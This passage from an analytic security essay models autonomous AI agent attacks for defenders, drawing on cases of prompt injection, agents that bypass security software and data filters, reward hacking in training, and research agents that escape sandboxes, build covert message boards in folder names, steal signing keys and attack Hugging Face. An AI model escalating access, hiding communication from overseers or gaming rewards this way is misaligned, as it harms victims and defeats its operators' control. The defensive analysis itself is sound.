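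Google's November forecast is consistent with this narrower reading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that the company expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, which implies that they had not yet arrived. The short summary on Google's blog, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, is much bolder and recommends a Google security product.

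Between September and November, Google went from seeing partly automated attacks to seeing one operation that had automated two connected stages. Some of the change was in what defenders could see. The campaigns Unit 42 reported had begun in July, and the attack on the universities started the day Google published its September report, so an analyst who relied on that report's statement would have been out of date almost at once.

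Together with the Hugging Face case, this is enough to accept that an attack can run for hours or days without continuous human direction. It is less clear that the outsiders' attacks were sophisticated. Google describes the new frameworks as able to find and exploit "low-complexity vulnerabilities", and Hultquist said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues". The agents at the universities found a new flaw, but they got in only after about a day of failed attempts. The Hugging Face intrusion is still by far the strongest example of a sophisticated attack without a human directing it.

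### When an outsider hijacks the agent

An organisation's own agent already has a credential and its permissions, which an intruder would otherwise need to steal. An outsider who can influence what the agent reads can try to use both. One common method is prompt injection, planting instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) warns that one poisoned data source is enough to make a trusted agent an "unauthorized conduit" into the organisation.

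Mandiant's testers needed to do little to make a company's internal AI assistant leak code. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes the test. The assistant managed the company's code repositories. The testers convinced it that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise and gave it a credential for an outside repository they controlled on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories there. It never exceeded its permissions, because it was allowed to read the repositories and GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites. Criminals are trying similar attacks. A group called TeamPCP has used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and AI security scanners.

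For this adversary, the analyst should record two goals, because the outsider wants the code while the agent is still trying to do its job. The analyst should record the agent's access, however little the outsider has, and add to any list of approved websites which accounts on those sites are acceptable. Threats of punishment don't deter the agent, and the outsider can be punished only if somebody identifies them. That is difficult because the logs show the company's own assistant using its own account. An investigator would need a record of what the assistant had read and who had written to it, which many organisations may not think to keep.

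Attackers can also hijack the software around an agent without influencing the agent itself. Google reports that a suspected North Korean group changed a settings file in its victims' code repositories so that starting Claude Code also downloaded a backdoor. The model made no decision in this attack, so better judgement would not have prevented it. The defence is to control who can change the settings.

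### Agents that exceed their task

An agent can attack its own organisation even when nobody has tampered with it. For *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, Irregular simulated the corporate network of a fictional firm, MegaCorp, and assigned three routine office jobs to agents running on standard commercial models. The agents' instructions didn't mention security or hacking.

In one job, a lead agent asked an analyst agent to fetch a document from the company's internal wiki, but the analyst agent was denied access. The lead agent would not accept this as a reason to fail. Under mounting pressure, the analyst agent read the wiki's source code, found a secret key there and used it to pose as an administrator. In another job, a single agent was asked to download files to a backup server. When the server's security software blocked a file that was in fact malware, the agent found an administrator's password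 in a local file, used it to switch off the software and completed the download.

In the remaining job, a writer agent and a reviewer agent turned technical documents into social media posts. A user asked for a post that included a system's credentials. The reviewer objected to the draft as a security risk, and the company's data filter blocked it. The writer argued that management had approved the content and that failing would cost the company money, and the reviewer gave in. The agents then got the password past the filter.

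Irregular concludes that the behaviour emerged without adversarial prompting. That fits the wiki and backup jobs, but the user in the social media job was malicious, so that case is closer to a hijacking. The agents' instructions also included encouragement that developers often use to make agents finish their work, such as telling them to analyse an error and find a way to proceed. Irregular counts this among the causes, along with unrestricted tools, obstacles that the agents treated as puzzles, and agents that encouraged one another. It reports offensive actions in "a meaningful fraction of runs", which is too vague to use in a risk estimate, so the experiments show only that this can happen under fairly ordinary conditions.

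Irregular also describes a real case from February 2026, in which a coding agent was trying to stop a web server and ran into an authentication barrier. It found another way to get full administrator rights and took them without asking. Agents can do damage without crossing any boundary. Mandiant describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive requests in under an hour, running up a bill of about $50,000.

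Security teams already plan for insiders, people who misuse legitimate access, and an agent that exceeds its task resembles one. It starts inside with a valid credential, and its first steps look like normal work. A dishonest employee may have a motive that investigators can look for, such as debt or a grievance, but the agents in Irregular's experiments had only their assigned tasks. The goal entry in the threat model should therefore list the agent's task and whatever might stand in its way. Irregular observes that agents often respond to an "access denied" message as a security researcher would, by investigating, where an ordinary employee would stop. The access entry should include credentials that the agent could find as well as those it was meant to have.

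The risk of losing their jobs or going to prison deters many employees. Agents face no comparable risk, so deterrence has to work on the companies that run them. SlashGear reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, alleging that it "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight". If each agent has its own credential, a company should easily be able to identify which of its agents misbehaved on its network. Attribution is much harder for an outside victim, as Hugging Face found.

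Agents differ from human insiders in two other ways that matter for planning. First, if one agent reacts to a blocked download by looking for an administrator's password, other copies with the same model and instructions may well do the same, whereas one employee's dishonesty is weak evidence about the rest of the staff. Second, agents are easier to test and control than employees, which helps the defender. A company can test an agent in a simulated office before giving it real access, read a record of its actions, and withdraw a permission the same afternoon.

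### A scale of human direction

The table orders the cases by how many decisions people had to make, not by harm. The six-hour credential campaign needed more human work than the attack on the universities and had far more victims.

| Human direction | What people did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step orders | Chose each action and asked a model for help with it | A Chinese-linked espionage group that, according to Google, asked several models for exploit scripts, phishing messages and help with errors |
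| Objectives and regular checks | Set the aims, then verified results before the agents built on them | GTG-1002 |
| Preparation, then handover | Got the foothold or won the agent's trust, and left it to carry on | Mandiant's six-hour campaign; Unit 42's campaigns; Mandiant's test of the code assistant |
| Target choice only | Named the target or the result they wanted | The universities, apart from one session; Irregular's social media job |
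| A standing instruction | Built a system that kept looking for flaws to exploit | exploit_agent, for finding and exploiting flaws only |
| None | Gave the agents a task that didn't call for an attack | Irregular's wiki and backup jobs; Hugging Face |

Some placements are uncertain. People may have picked exploit_agent's targets one by one, which would move it up a row. Unit 42's agents may have had more human help than their commands show. OpenAI's staff had given the July agents a hacking test, so the attack on Hugging Face was closer to their assigned work than anything in Irregular's simulated office.

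The 37 hours of skilled work that protected the accounting firm will still deter attackers who give step-by-step orders, and to some extent those who have to get the foothold themselves. The firm is much less protected against someone who gives a group of agents a list of addresses, because adding the firm to the list takes almost no effort.

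## Persistence in effort, access and retained findings

OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the July attack to be persistent, meaning that it kept working on hard problems. In the same August report, OpenAI also describes a "persistent" user account, which an agent created on the package server so that agents could log in again. In the passage on threat models, the company warns that agents can "persist across tasks", which refers mostly to what one agent leaves behind for another.

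Persistence can mean sustained effort, lasting access or retained findings. Sustained effort means continuing to try, lasting access means being able to return to a system, and retained findings are knowledge or material that stays usable after whoever found it has stopped. By persistence, security specialists usually mean lasting access and AI developers usually mean sustained effort, so "persistent attacker" in a threat model could mean either unless it is explained.

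Effort, access and retained findings can each persist without the others. The agents that attacked the East Asian universities kept trying for nearly a day before they had a foothold. Wijk and colleagues quote a July agent that had lost its access, mistook the error message for a sign of heavy traffic and decided to wait for the service to recover. Access can also persist without effort. On 9 July, agents got OpenAI's package server to issue access tokens (credentials with an expiry date) that were valid for a year, whether or not anyone kept using them. Findings can survive the loss of both effort and access. When the agents' computing environments crashed and restarted, wiping recent work, some agents kept backup copies of their notes on the shared message board.

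### Why many weaknesses go unused

Most organisations have weaknesses that nobody attacks. Florêncio and Herley (2013) ask why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* The economic explanation is that a break-in takes hours of a skilled person's time, which attackers spend where it brings the best return. An attack is worth making only if the chance of success multiplied by the value of the prize is greater than the cost of trying.

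The accounting firm shows how much protection this can give. Suppose a skilled intruder's time is worth $100 an hour and the clients' tax records would sell for $2,000 (both figures are invented). The 37-hour route costs $3,700, so it loses money even if it is certain to work. An intruder with poor judgement might try it anyway, but one person could complete only about 54 attacks of this length in a working year of 2,000 hours. The firm is safe mainly because there are many others like it. If there are 10,000, each has about a half a per cent chance of being chosen by this intruder in a given year.

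Suppose an agent can make the attempt for $50 of computing and ten minutes of its operator's time, about $67 in all. Even if it succeeds only one time in twenty, the average return is $100, so the attack is profitable. The operator can then try the other 9,999 firms too, until the computing budget runs out.

Attacks still take people's time and money. Criminals have to sell the records or extort the firm, which may take them longer than the break-in. Long-running agents are also expensive. OpenAI let some of its July agents reason far more than any of its products allow, and an outsider would have to pay for that much computing or steal it. But if an organisation relied on attackers being too busy, its protection now depends on the price of computing, which it can't control.

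### What repeated tries add up to

When tries take little effort, an attacker can make many of them, and small chances of success accumulate. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n tries then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 per cent, that chance is 63 per cent after 100 tries and 95 per cent after 300. As a rule of thumb, an attacker needs about 3/p tries for a 95 per cent chance of success.

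| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 300 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attempts can come from one agent over several weeks or from many agents at once. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks in July. If only one agent in 10,000 found a way out of its sandbox, a group of 20,000 would have an 86 per cent chance of including at least one that did, while a test with ten agents would probably show nothing wrong.

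The formula's weak point is that it assumes the tries are independent. An analyst who puts p at 1 per cent is often unsure what kind of barrier the agent faces. For example, the barrier may be equally likely to have no flaw or to have one that each try has a 2 per cent chance of finding. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of success after 100 tries is now 43 per cent, and it never goes above 50 per cent. Copies of the same model may also try the same approaches, in which case the thousandth copy adds much less than the tenth.

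Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Suppose that one of 100 possible passwords is correct. An attacker who guesses at random and forgets which passwords have failed has about a 63 per cent chance of finding it within 100 guesses. An attacker who keeps a list of failed guesses is certain to find it by the hundredth. Retained findings therefore make effort more productive, even when they are all failures.

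Repeated attempts don't help when p, the chance of success per attempt, is zero. If the 30,000 failed logins at the universities had been independent attempts, they would suggest that each guess had less than about a one in 10,000 chance of success, and the true chance may well have been zero. The agents got in through a different program. An analyst who examined only the login page would have been right to call it strong, but the attack would still have succeeded.

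### What blocked agents did in July

The July test contained many tasks where p was zero or close to it. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. But 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

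Some of the 198 tasks may be solvable, and the number is already lower than the 30 to 40 per cent, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, that the benchmark's creators estimate are impossible. Their estimate may be too high, or models may have reached some correct answers by routes that the creators would not accept and OpenAI's scorer did not check.

The test's design explains part of the 93 per cent. An agent that solves its task hands in the answer and stops, so the agents still running after many hours are mostly the ones that got stuck. They also have time to examine their surroundings. OpenAI considers the difficulty of the tasks a significant reason why agents began probing the sandbox and eventually found the message board. The agents often make this connection in their own reasoning. Wijk and colleagues quote one that knew attacking outside systems was beyond its task but carried on because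 the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

OpenAI also compared agents by reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much a model may write for itself while working through a problem. Participation in the message board rose with reasoning effort. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published with the technical report, attributes the incident mainly to agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort.

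This result has two possible explanations. Longer reasoning may make a model more willing to consider prohibited methods, and OpenAI reports that some agents pursued riskier strategies as they used more effort. An agent that runs longer also has more chances to come across the board, as the formula predicts, even if its willingness never changes. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, and hard tasks use more reasoning anyway. For a defender the practical result is much the same, since a larger reasoning budget gives the agent more attempts at things it was never supposed to touch.

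Agents rarely gave up, but their extra effort did not bring better judgement. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the correct flag because they were wrong about the scorer. A human attacker who already had the flag might have left. This makes the usual advice to ask what an attacker would gain from a system less reliable against an agent that has misunderstood its goal.

An agent's persistence also depends on how people set it up. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and standing instructions that its customers get. This is encouraging for companies worried about their own agents, but it offers little reassurance about criminals, who will choose whatever instructions keep the agents going.

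### Access that lasted

The July agents also had conventional footholds. On 26 June they created two administrator accounts on OpenAI's package server, then added their own small programs that let them run commands there. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents kept their access for about nine days, until OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July.

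At Hugging Face, an agent installed a control program on the workers. The program checked for new instructions every five seconds, so agents could command a worker without breaking into it again. Together with the hijacked machine that joined the private network, these workers gave the agents several ways back in.

The usual remedies worked against these footholds. OpenAI replaced the server, which removed the agents' accounts and programs. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, so the remaining agents' keys stopped working.

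### Where findings live

Files in shared systems are the most visible kind of retained finding. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files on the main message board. About 700 of them fall outside 7 to 13 July and must be later, since OpenAI's rebuild had erased everything earlier. The most important coordinators had stopped running on 12 July, but later agents still found the board and adopted a method earlier agents had devised for proving who had written a message. OpenAI reports that during training such channels often began when a single agent left itself a note as a memory aid and others came across it.

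Notes can also pass directly from one agent to its replacement. About ten hours after the main board appeared, the agent that had started it met a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it a compressed file of findings. The new agent saw that the first had already inspected a piece of source code and concluded that it didn't need to repeat the inspection. Both agents were running at the time, so this is partly a case of sharing, but the file would have been just as useful if the first agent had already stopped.

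Credentials that still work are the most valuable findings, because using one takes almost no skill. After an agent posted Hugging Face production credentials on the board on 11 July, agents in other test runs used them. An agent running on GPT-5.6 used one to read ten protected rows of a dataset without repeating the break-in.

The least familiar place for findings to persist is the model itself. OpenAI trains models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the page had no way to set one. The agent took full control of the machine to change the time, and training rewarded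 that too. This kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised contact between agents stayed about the same, but more serious forms, such as passing data to each other, rose sharply.

A habit learned this way is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so every new copy of the model starts with it. Deleting a server doesn't remove the habit. OpenAI's rebuild of the package server in early July came close to testing this, because it also wiped the message board. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on its first day, but agents were back on the internet within two days. By the afternoon of 8 July they were leaving each other messages again, this time in folder names. OpenAI points out that these research agents had trained during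 the weeks when earlier agents were using the old server for messages and internet access.

In May, agents had taken 18 days to go from the first failed attempt to a working connection. The faster return in July could mean that training had taught the model where to look. But the July test also had far more agents running at once, some with very large budgets, and OpenAI had built the model to be persistent, so the comparison proves little about habits. OpenAI's other evidence comes from its own monitoring systems, which reviewed the models' written reasoning once the company knew what to look for. The company says only that the training "likely" made the idea of a message board more evident.

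The idea may not have been hard to come up with. The agent that set up the main board on the evening of 8 July didn't know that others had started a different one hours earlier. It noticed that it could create folders, realised that other agents would see the names, and worked out the rest. So a model may rediscover the trick without any memory of it. Wiping an intruder's notes therefore sets it back only on findings that a fresh copy couldn't quickly work out again.

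This matters less for outside attackers who rent a commercial model, since they usually can't train habits into it. They can still give it written instructions, as the attacker did with the coding chatbot in the six-hour credential campaign Mandiant described. The same instructions can be given to any number of later agents, including ones running on a different company's model.

### The return on 19 July

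On 13 July, agents broke into the rebuilt package server and stole its signing key, which the server uses to mark access tokens as genuine. Anyone who has the key can make a new administrator token at any time. The agents left the key material, the means of decrypting it and some code for forging tokens in parts of the server's storage that could be read without logging in.

Six days later, agents in a separate test run found this material. They were running on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra but with different later training. They decrypted the key and created a new administrator token, which the server accepted. According to OpenAI, they did not need to maintain an implant, a hidden program that keeps access open for an intruder. The agents would have got in even if a search of the server an hour earlier had found no suspicious programs or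 unfamiliar accounts.

They then gained administrator control of a cluster of machines that supported OpenAI's research environment. That day, agents also read 956 secrets from the company's cloud storage for credentials, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. In another run, agents took control of an underlying machine using a recently published Linux flaw, which they adapted to work there, rather than the old key.

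The case shows that agents can benefit from findings they had no part in making, even when they run on a different model. It doesn't show that the findings would still have worked after a clean-up, because nobody had replaced the key or searched the storage. OpenAI did not discover the theft of 13 July until it investigated the alert of 19 July. The agents were also working inside the same company's network as their predecessors. Two unrelated criminal groups would normally have no shared storage in which to find each other's notes, though the public places where the July agents kept stolen data could have served that purpose for anyone who came across them.

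### When an incident is over

Companies commonly treat an incident as over once they have stopped the intruder's programs, deleted its accounts and closed the way in. These steps remove the intruder's access but do not stop the attacker from trying again. The attacker's findings may also remain valid, so the next intruder could start partway along the path. If the accounting firm wipes its reception computer after a break-in but keeps the same backup password, anyone who knows the password needs 7 hours of work instead of 37.

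OpenAI's response after 19 July gives an idea of what a fuller clean-up involves. In the first hours of 20 July, staff shut down six programs that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts. The company then rebuilt the compromised cluster, along with its database and storage, and removed the package server from the research environment. It also had to remove the model. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every use of that model family, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

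Different findings need different remedies:

| What remains | Example from July | What ends its usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on the organisation's own systems | The message board | Finding and deleting them, including in caches and temporary storage |
| Copies held elsewhere | Files in the Organization 1 account | The provider's help, and an assumption that further copies exist |
| Working credentials | The package server's signing key | Replacing each one and cancelling whatever it has been used to issue |
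| Knowledge of a flaw | Hugging Face's dataset processing | Repairing the flaw |
| Knowledge of the system | Hugging Face's source code and the list of about 54 connected systems | Nothing, short of rebuilding the system differently |
| Habits in a model | Looking for a shared server to use as a message board | Withdrawing the model or retraining it, if the organisation controls it |

Only the company that runs the model can apply the last remedy, so Hugging Face could not have used it. A victim also can't recall copied source code. Its best course is to plan for a future intruder who has read the code, which mainly means not relying on anything in it remaining secret.

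Thieves have long sold stolen passwords, and careful investigators already replace any that an intruder might have seen. That work is slow because a single stolen key may open dozens of other services, so companies are tempted to replace only the credentials they can show an intruder used. This is safe only if the other stolen credentials are never used. In the past they often weren't, because somebody had to read through the stolen material, recognise what was valuable and decide it was worth the effort. But an agent can search thousands of files for a working key as a minor step in another task.

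The accounting firm should therefore change its backup password after any break-in on the reception computer, even if the logs contain no sign that the intruder opened the settings file. Changing the password takes a few minutes, while finding out whether somebody copied it could take days and might still be inconclusive.

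## Shared discoveries between agents

A shared discovery is a finding by one agent that other agents can use without repeating the work. It may be a working credential, a flaw, a piece of code, or the knowledge that some approach fails. A password copied by one agent, for example, works for any other agent that has it. When many agents run at once, each can solve a different part of an attack and then use the others' solutions.

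### Helpers, botnets and criminal markets

An agent can already start helper agents, give each a part of the job and collect the answers. This lead agent decides who else learns of the helpers' findings, so stopping it normally ends the effort. Agents that share discoveries by posting them where others can read them don't need a lead, and a discovery may help an agent that has never had contact with the one that posted it.

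A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that carry out their operator's orders. It can be much larger than the July group, but its machines all run the same program. If one machine finds something useful, the others carry on as before until the operator sends new orders.

Criminals who trade with one another come closer to this kind of sharing. Some break into companies only to sell the access, and others sell exploits, which saves the buyer the work. But selling takes time, and a seller has reason to hold back whatever could be sold again. The July agents mostly gave their findings away. Wijk and colleagues found a few trades, such as two agents that agreed to look after each other's files, but they didn't notice any agents using the group's work without contributing to it. Criminals' agents may not share as freely. The July agents were all trying to pass the same test, and OpenAI had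 trained most of them to cooperate. Agents working for rival gangs would have less reason to help one another, so defenders should expect sharing mainly among agents with the same operator.

### The message board

OpenAI meant the July agents to work alone, but some noticed other agents' downloads on the package server before any agent had written a message. At about 23:00 on 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers counted about 37,000 entries that passed on information or ideas, 19,000 that asked for something and 6,700 that reported results.

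The agents also divided up the work. The newcomer with the large budget, which had taken over the first agent's notes, reasoned that too many agents were duplicating one another's work and sent out hundreds of assignments. These made up about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

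Agents made up rules for shared resources. A file could have an owner, and any agent could veto an action or ask the others to hold off. The rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access but dropped the idea after a second agent vetoed it as social engineering.

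Agents on the board built on each other's requests and findings. On the morning of 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone could log in. About a day later, another agent found the exposed credentials (OpenAI counts 14) and posted them. Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials also found the flaw that disclosed a worker's files, and a second agent reproduced it and posted the method. The share of the board's agents involved in the attack rose from about 20 per cent before that flaw was found to more than 90 per cent by the afternoon. An agent in a separate test run took a production credential from the board, used it to get credentials for cloud storage, and reported that those worked too.

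### Whether the agents needed one another

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several results that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest example concerns the scorer, which agents can't observe because they stop running when they hand in their answers. On 9 July an agent realised that a volunteer could leave behind a small program that would report to the board after the volunteer had stopped. Some early versions set off false alarms, and several later ones failed. On 11 July, after about a dozen agents had offered suggestions and code, one volunteer's program sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The volunteer gained nothing from this, because it had already finished.

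Other experiments put the volunteer's own task at risk. Some agents hoped that a target program would come back after a crash as an easier version they had built. To test this, an agent had to crash its own target, and it would almost certainly fail its task if the idea was wrong. Coordinators appointed recruiters to look for agents with little computing budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their word. Another agent, asked to give up a very large remaining budget for an experiment on the scorer, hesitated and then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent working alone can't learn much this way because it has only one task to lose.

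The researchers say they can't easily tell how much of the agents' coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period the researchers examined, and nobody has run the same number of agents without a board for comparison. The researchers also warn that the model they used to read the transcripts may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

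The evidence that the intrusion itself needed a group is weaker. OpenAI attributes the principal chain of the compromise to "an instance of this model", which suggests a single agent did much of it. Wijk and colleagues trace the credentials and the first flaw to one agent and the first commands on a worker to another. Either way, the board clearly widened the attack and probably sped it up, but a single agent with enough time might still have got in.

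### The Recon server

Criminals have also built stores of findings for agents. Help Net Security reports that Google's analysts found a server open to the internet that was running Recon, a framework for scouting targets and managing stolen credentials. Its files included instructions for agents, a file of "knowledge", another on vulnerability research by agents, and a memory directory. Shortly after Google detected the server, the open directory became a working dashboard that sorted, checked and managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets in real time.

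The checking is valuable because many stolen passwords no longer work, and a list of working ones saves every later user from having to test them. Some of the secrets were keys for AI services. Google counts the cost of the best models and of computing among the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI, and a stolen key shifts that cost to the key's owner. A store like this could therefore help pay for the agents that add to it.

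The server is weaker evidence of sharing than the July board. Its file names suggest that agents could look up what earlier runs had learned, but a single agent rereading its own notes would leave the same files. Help Net Security does not report how many agents there were or describe any exchange between them.

### Four steps and a hundred agents

A calculation with invented figures shows why sharing could matter so much. Suppose an attack path has four steps, like the one through the accounting firm, and 100 agents attack the same target. Each agent gets one try at each step it reaches, with a 5 per cent chance of success.

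An isolated agent has to solve all four steps itself, and its chance of doing so is 0.05^4, or one in 160,000. With N agents, k steps and a chance p of solving each step, the chance that at least one isolated agent solves them all is 1 − (1 − p^k)^N, which is 0.06 per cent here.

If agents share every step they solve, the group needs only one success per step. As with repeated tries by one agent, the chance of at least one success at a given step is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or 99.4 per cent here. The group's chance of completing all k steps is therefore (1 − (1 − p)^N)^k, or about 98 per cent. Roughly 600,000 isolated agents would have the same chance.

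| Agents | Isolated | Sharing every solved step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006% | 2.6% |
| 30 | 0.02% | 38% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | over 99.9% |

Ten agents that share discoveries do better than a thousand that don't, and sharing doesn't require more attempts. If the 100 sharing agents took turns and moved on as soon as one of them solved a step, they would need about 80 attempts on average. The 100 isolated agents make about 105, nearly all of them at the first step. About five get past it, and each then faces the second step alone with a 5 per cent chance of solving it.

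A single agent that could make 100 tries at each step would also succeed 98 per cent of the time, but it would take longer because it would have to make its tries one after another. Sharing discoveries therefore gives a large group of short-lived agents much of what persistence gives one long-lived agent.

### Copies that fail alike

The 98 per cent figure assumes that the agents fail independently, but copies of one model don't, because they have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. Suppose each step has a 20 per cent chance of being beyond every copy. All four steps would then be within reach only 41 per cent of the time (0.8 to the fourth power), and adding agents could not raise success above that. The 100 sharing agents would succeed about 40 per cent of the time, still far more often than isolated agents, which would succeed about 0.03 per cent of the time.

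Adding a different model raises the ceiling, which adding copies of the same model cannot do. If the two models' blind spots were independent, the chance that a step was beyond both would be 4 per cent, and the ceiling would rise to 85 per cent. Real models' blind spots probably overlap more, since companies train them on much of the same text. Still, an analyst estimating what a group of agents can do should consider how many different models it uses as well as how many agents.

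Nearly all the July agents ran on one model, and they made the same mistake about the scorer. The board helped spread it. The agent that started the board told its successor, as a fact, that the scorer was strict. The agents couldn't easily discover the mistake because they never saw their own scores.

Being copies may also have helped the agents understand each other. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short and cryptic to make sense on their own, and suggest that instances of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, may already have much of the context. Copies also tend to have the same ideas. For example, two agents separately invented personal mailboxes on the board within about five hours of each other. If copies would soon rediscover a finding anyway, sharing it adds less than the formula implies.

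### Findings that don't transfer

The July agents had unusually good conditions for sharing because they worked in near-identical sandboxes, some on exactly the same task. Agents attacking different companies would have less to share. The accounting firm's backup password would be useless at another firm, but a flaw in its remote-access program would work at any firm running the same version.

Some findings work only for the agent that made them, even when other agents attack the same target. For example, a system may accept a credential only from the machine it was issued to. How much this helps the defender depends on where in the path it happens. If every agent has to solve the last of the four steps for itself, the group's chance of success stays at 98 per cent, because all 100 can reach that step and one success is enough. If every agent has to solve the first step for itself, only about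 five get in, and the group's chance falls to about 1.6 per cent even though those five can still share what they find.

A defender would therefore gain most by making the first step hard to share. However, an agent that has got in can relay commands from agents that haven't. The control program on Hugging Face's workers did this in July, letting agents use machines that others had broken into. The 1.6 per cent applies only if the defender can also prevent this relaying.

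### The cost of sharing and the spread of errors

Reading and writing messages takes effort that an agent could use for the attack. If the lost effort halved each agent's chance of success at every step, to 2.5 per cent, the group of 100 would still succeed 72 per cent of the time. Agents would do better in isolation only if sharing were very wasteful.

The July agents wasted a lot. By the evening of 9 July, just listing the board's messages produced 14 megabytes of text, and the clutter led agents to set up the mailboxes. About a fifth of the files the researchers identified were corrupted or incomplete. Agents also overwrote one another's work, and one complained, in the researchers' paraphrase, that somebody "reckless or malign" had changed something it was about to run.

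Both errors and corrections spread through the board. The agents' computing environments kept crashing and restarting, and many agents wanted to know why. One agent tried to provoke a restart at another's urging and never came back. Within about ten minutes, others had posted warnings not to repeat the test, so the rest of the group learned of the danger without each agent having to risk the test itself. When an agent blamed the restarts on a lack of memory, others reported cases that didn't fit, and the idea lost support. But another agent wrongly concluded that the restarts came at regular intervals and persuaded several agents to hurry their experiments before a wave of restarts that never came.

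The board also had no way to prove who had written a message. On 13 July, an agent admitted it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began to use digital signatures, which let a reader check that the holder of a particular key wrote a message. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

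### What isolation has to cover

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, which is the usual way to isolate jobs on a computer system. This isolation stops one job from reading another's memory or files, but it did not stop the agents from using a service that they all had good reason to use.

The agents set up a message board using access they already had, so fixing every vulnerability in the server would not have disabled the board. OpenAI reports that in May they used the shared login the company had given them for fetching packages. In July, after OpenAI had tightened access to the server, the permissions needed to install packages still let agents create folders and read the names of other agents' folders, which was enough for a message board.

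Isolation between workloads now has to cover any shared service that one workload can write to and another can read, whatever its purpose. This can include searchable logs, issue trackers and test databases as well as package caches and shared storage. Writing includes side effects, such as a request that makes a server keep a copy of something, and reading includes seeing names and listings as well as file contents. A practical test is whether anything one job does could be visible to another.

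A company can close such a channel by giving each run its own copy of the service or by making the shared copy read-only. Both options add expense or inconvenience, since many jobs need the same files from a shared cache. Agents with open internet access are still not isolated from one another, however well their containers work, because two jobs can leave notes for each other on a public website that both can reach. The July agents passed some material through Hugging Face datasets and an outside file service.

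OpenAI argues that communication between agents isn't inherently a problem. Where agents need to work together, the company can give them a channel that its staff can read. It still needs to close other channels, because agents with an official one may find unofficial ones. According to Wijk and colleagues, other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

These measures work only on agents that run on the organisation's own systems. Outside attackers can keep a shared store on their own server, as Recon's operator did, and their victims can't remove it. Victims can only make its contents less useful, mainly by cancelling exposed credentials quickly and limiting where each one works.

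## How separate weaknesses join into an attack path

The calculation with four steps and a hundred agents assumed that each step makes the next one possible. In a real network, that depends on which weaknesses can be combined. Analysts work this out with an attack graph, a map of all known attack paths through a system. They build it from what each step requires and what it gives the attacker.

### Conditions and results

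Professional testers who break into systems to find weaknesses used to draw these maps by hand. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing call this tedious, error-prone and impractical for large systems. Oleg Sheyner and others automated the drawing in a 2002 paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's 2004 report for the US Air Force, *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*.

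An attack graph can model the state of a network as a list of facts, such as which programs each machine runs, which flaws those programs have, which machines can connect to each other and what rights the intruder has on each machine. Each step is a rule that the intruder can apply if its conditions hold in the current state, and its results change that state. Formally, the graph is a tuple (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ), where S is the set of states, τ is the set of single steps from one state to another, S₀ is the set of states in which the intruder may start, and Sₛ is the set of states in which the intruder has succeeded. An attack is any chain of steps in τ that leads from a state in S₀ to a state in Sₛ.

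Their example has two machines behind a firewall, one of them running a database. An alarm system watches traffic that crosses the firewall but not traffic between the two machines. The intruder wants administrator rights on the database machine without setting off the alarm, and one way to get them has four steps:

1. A flaw in the other machine's remote-login service gives the intruder administrator rights there.
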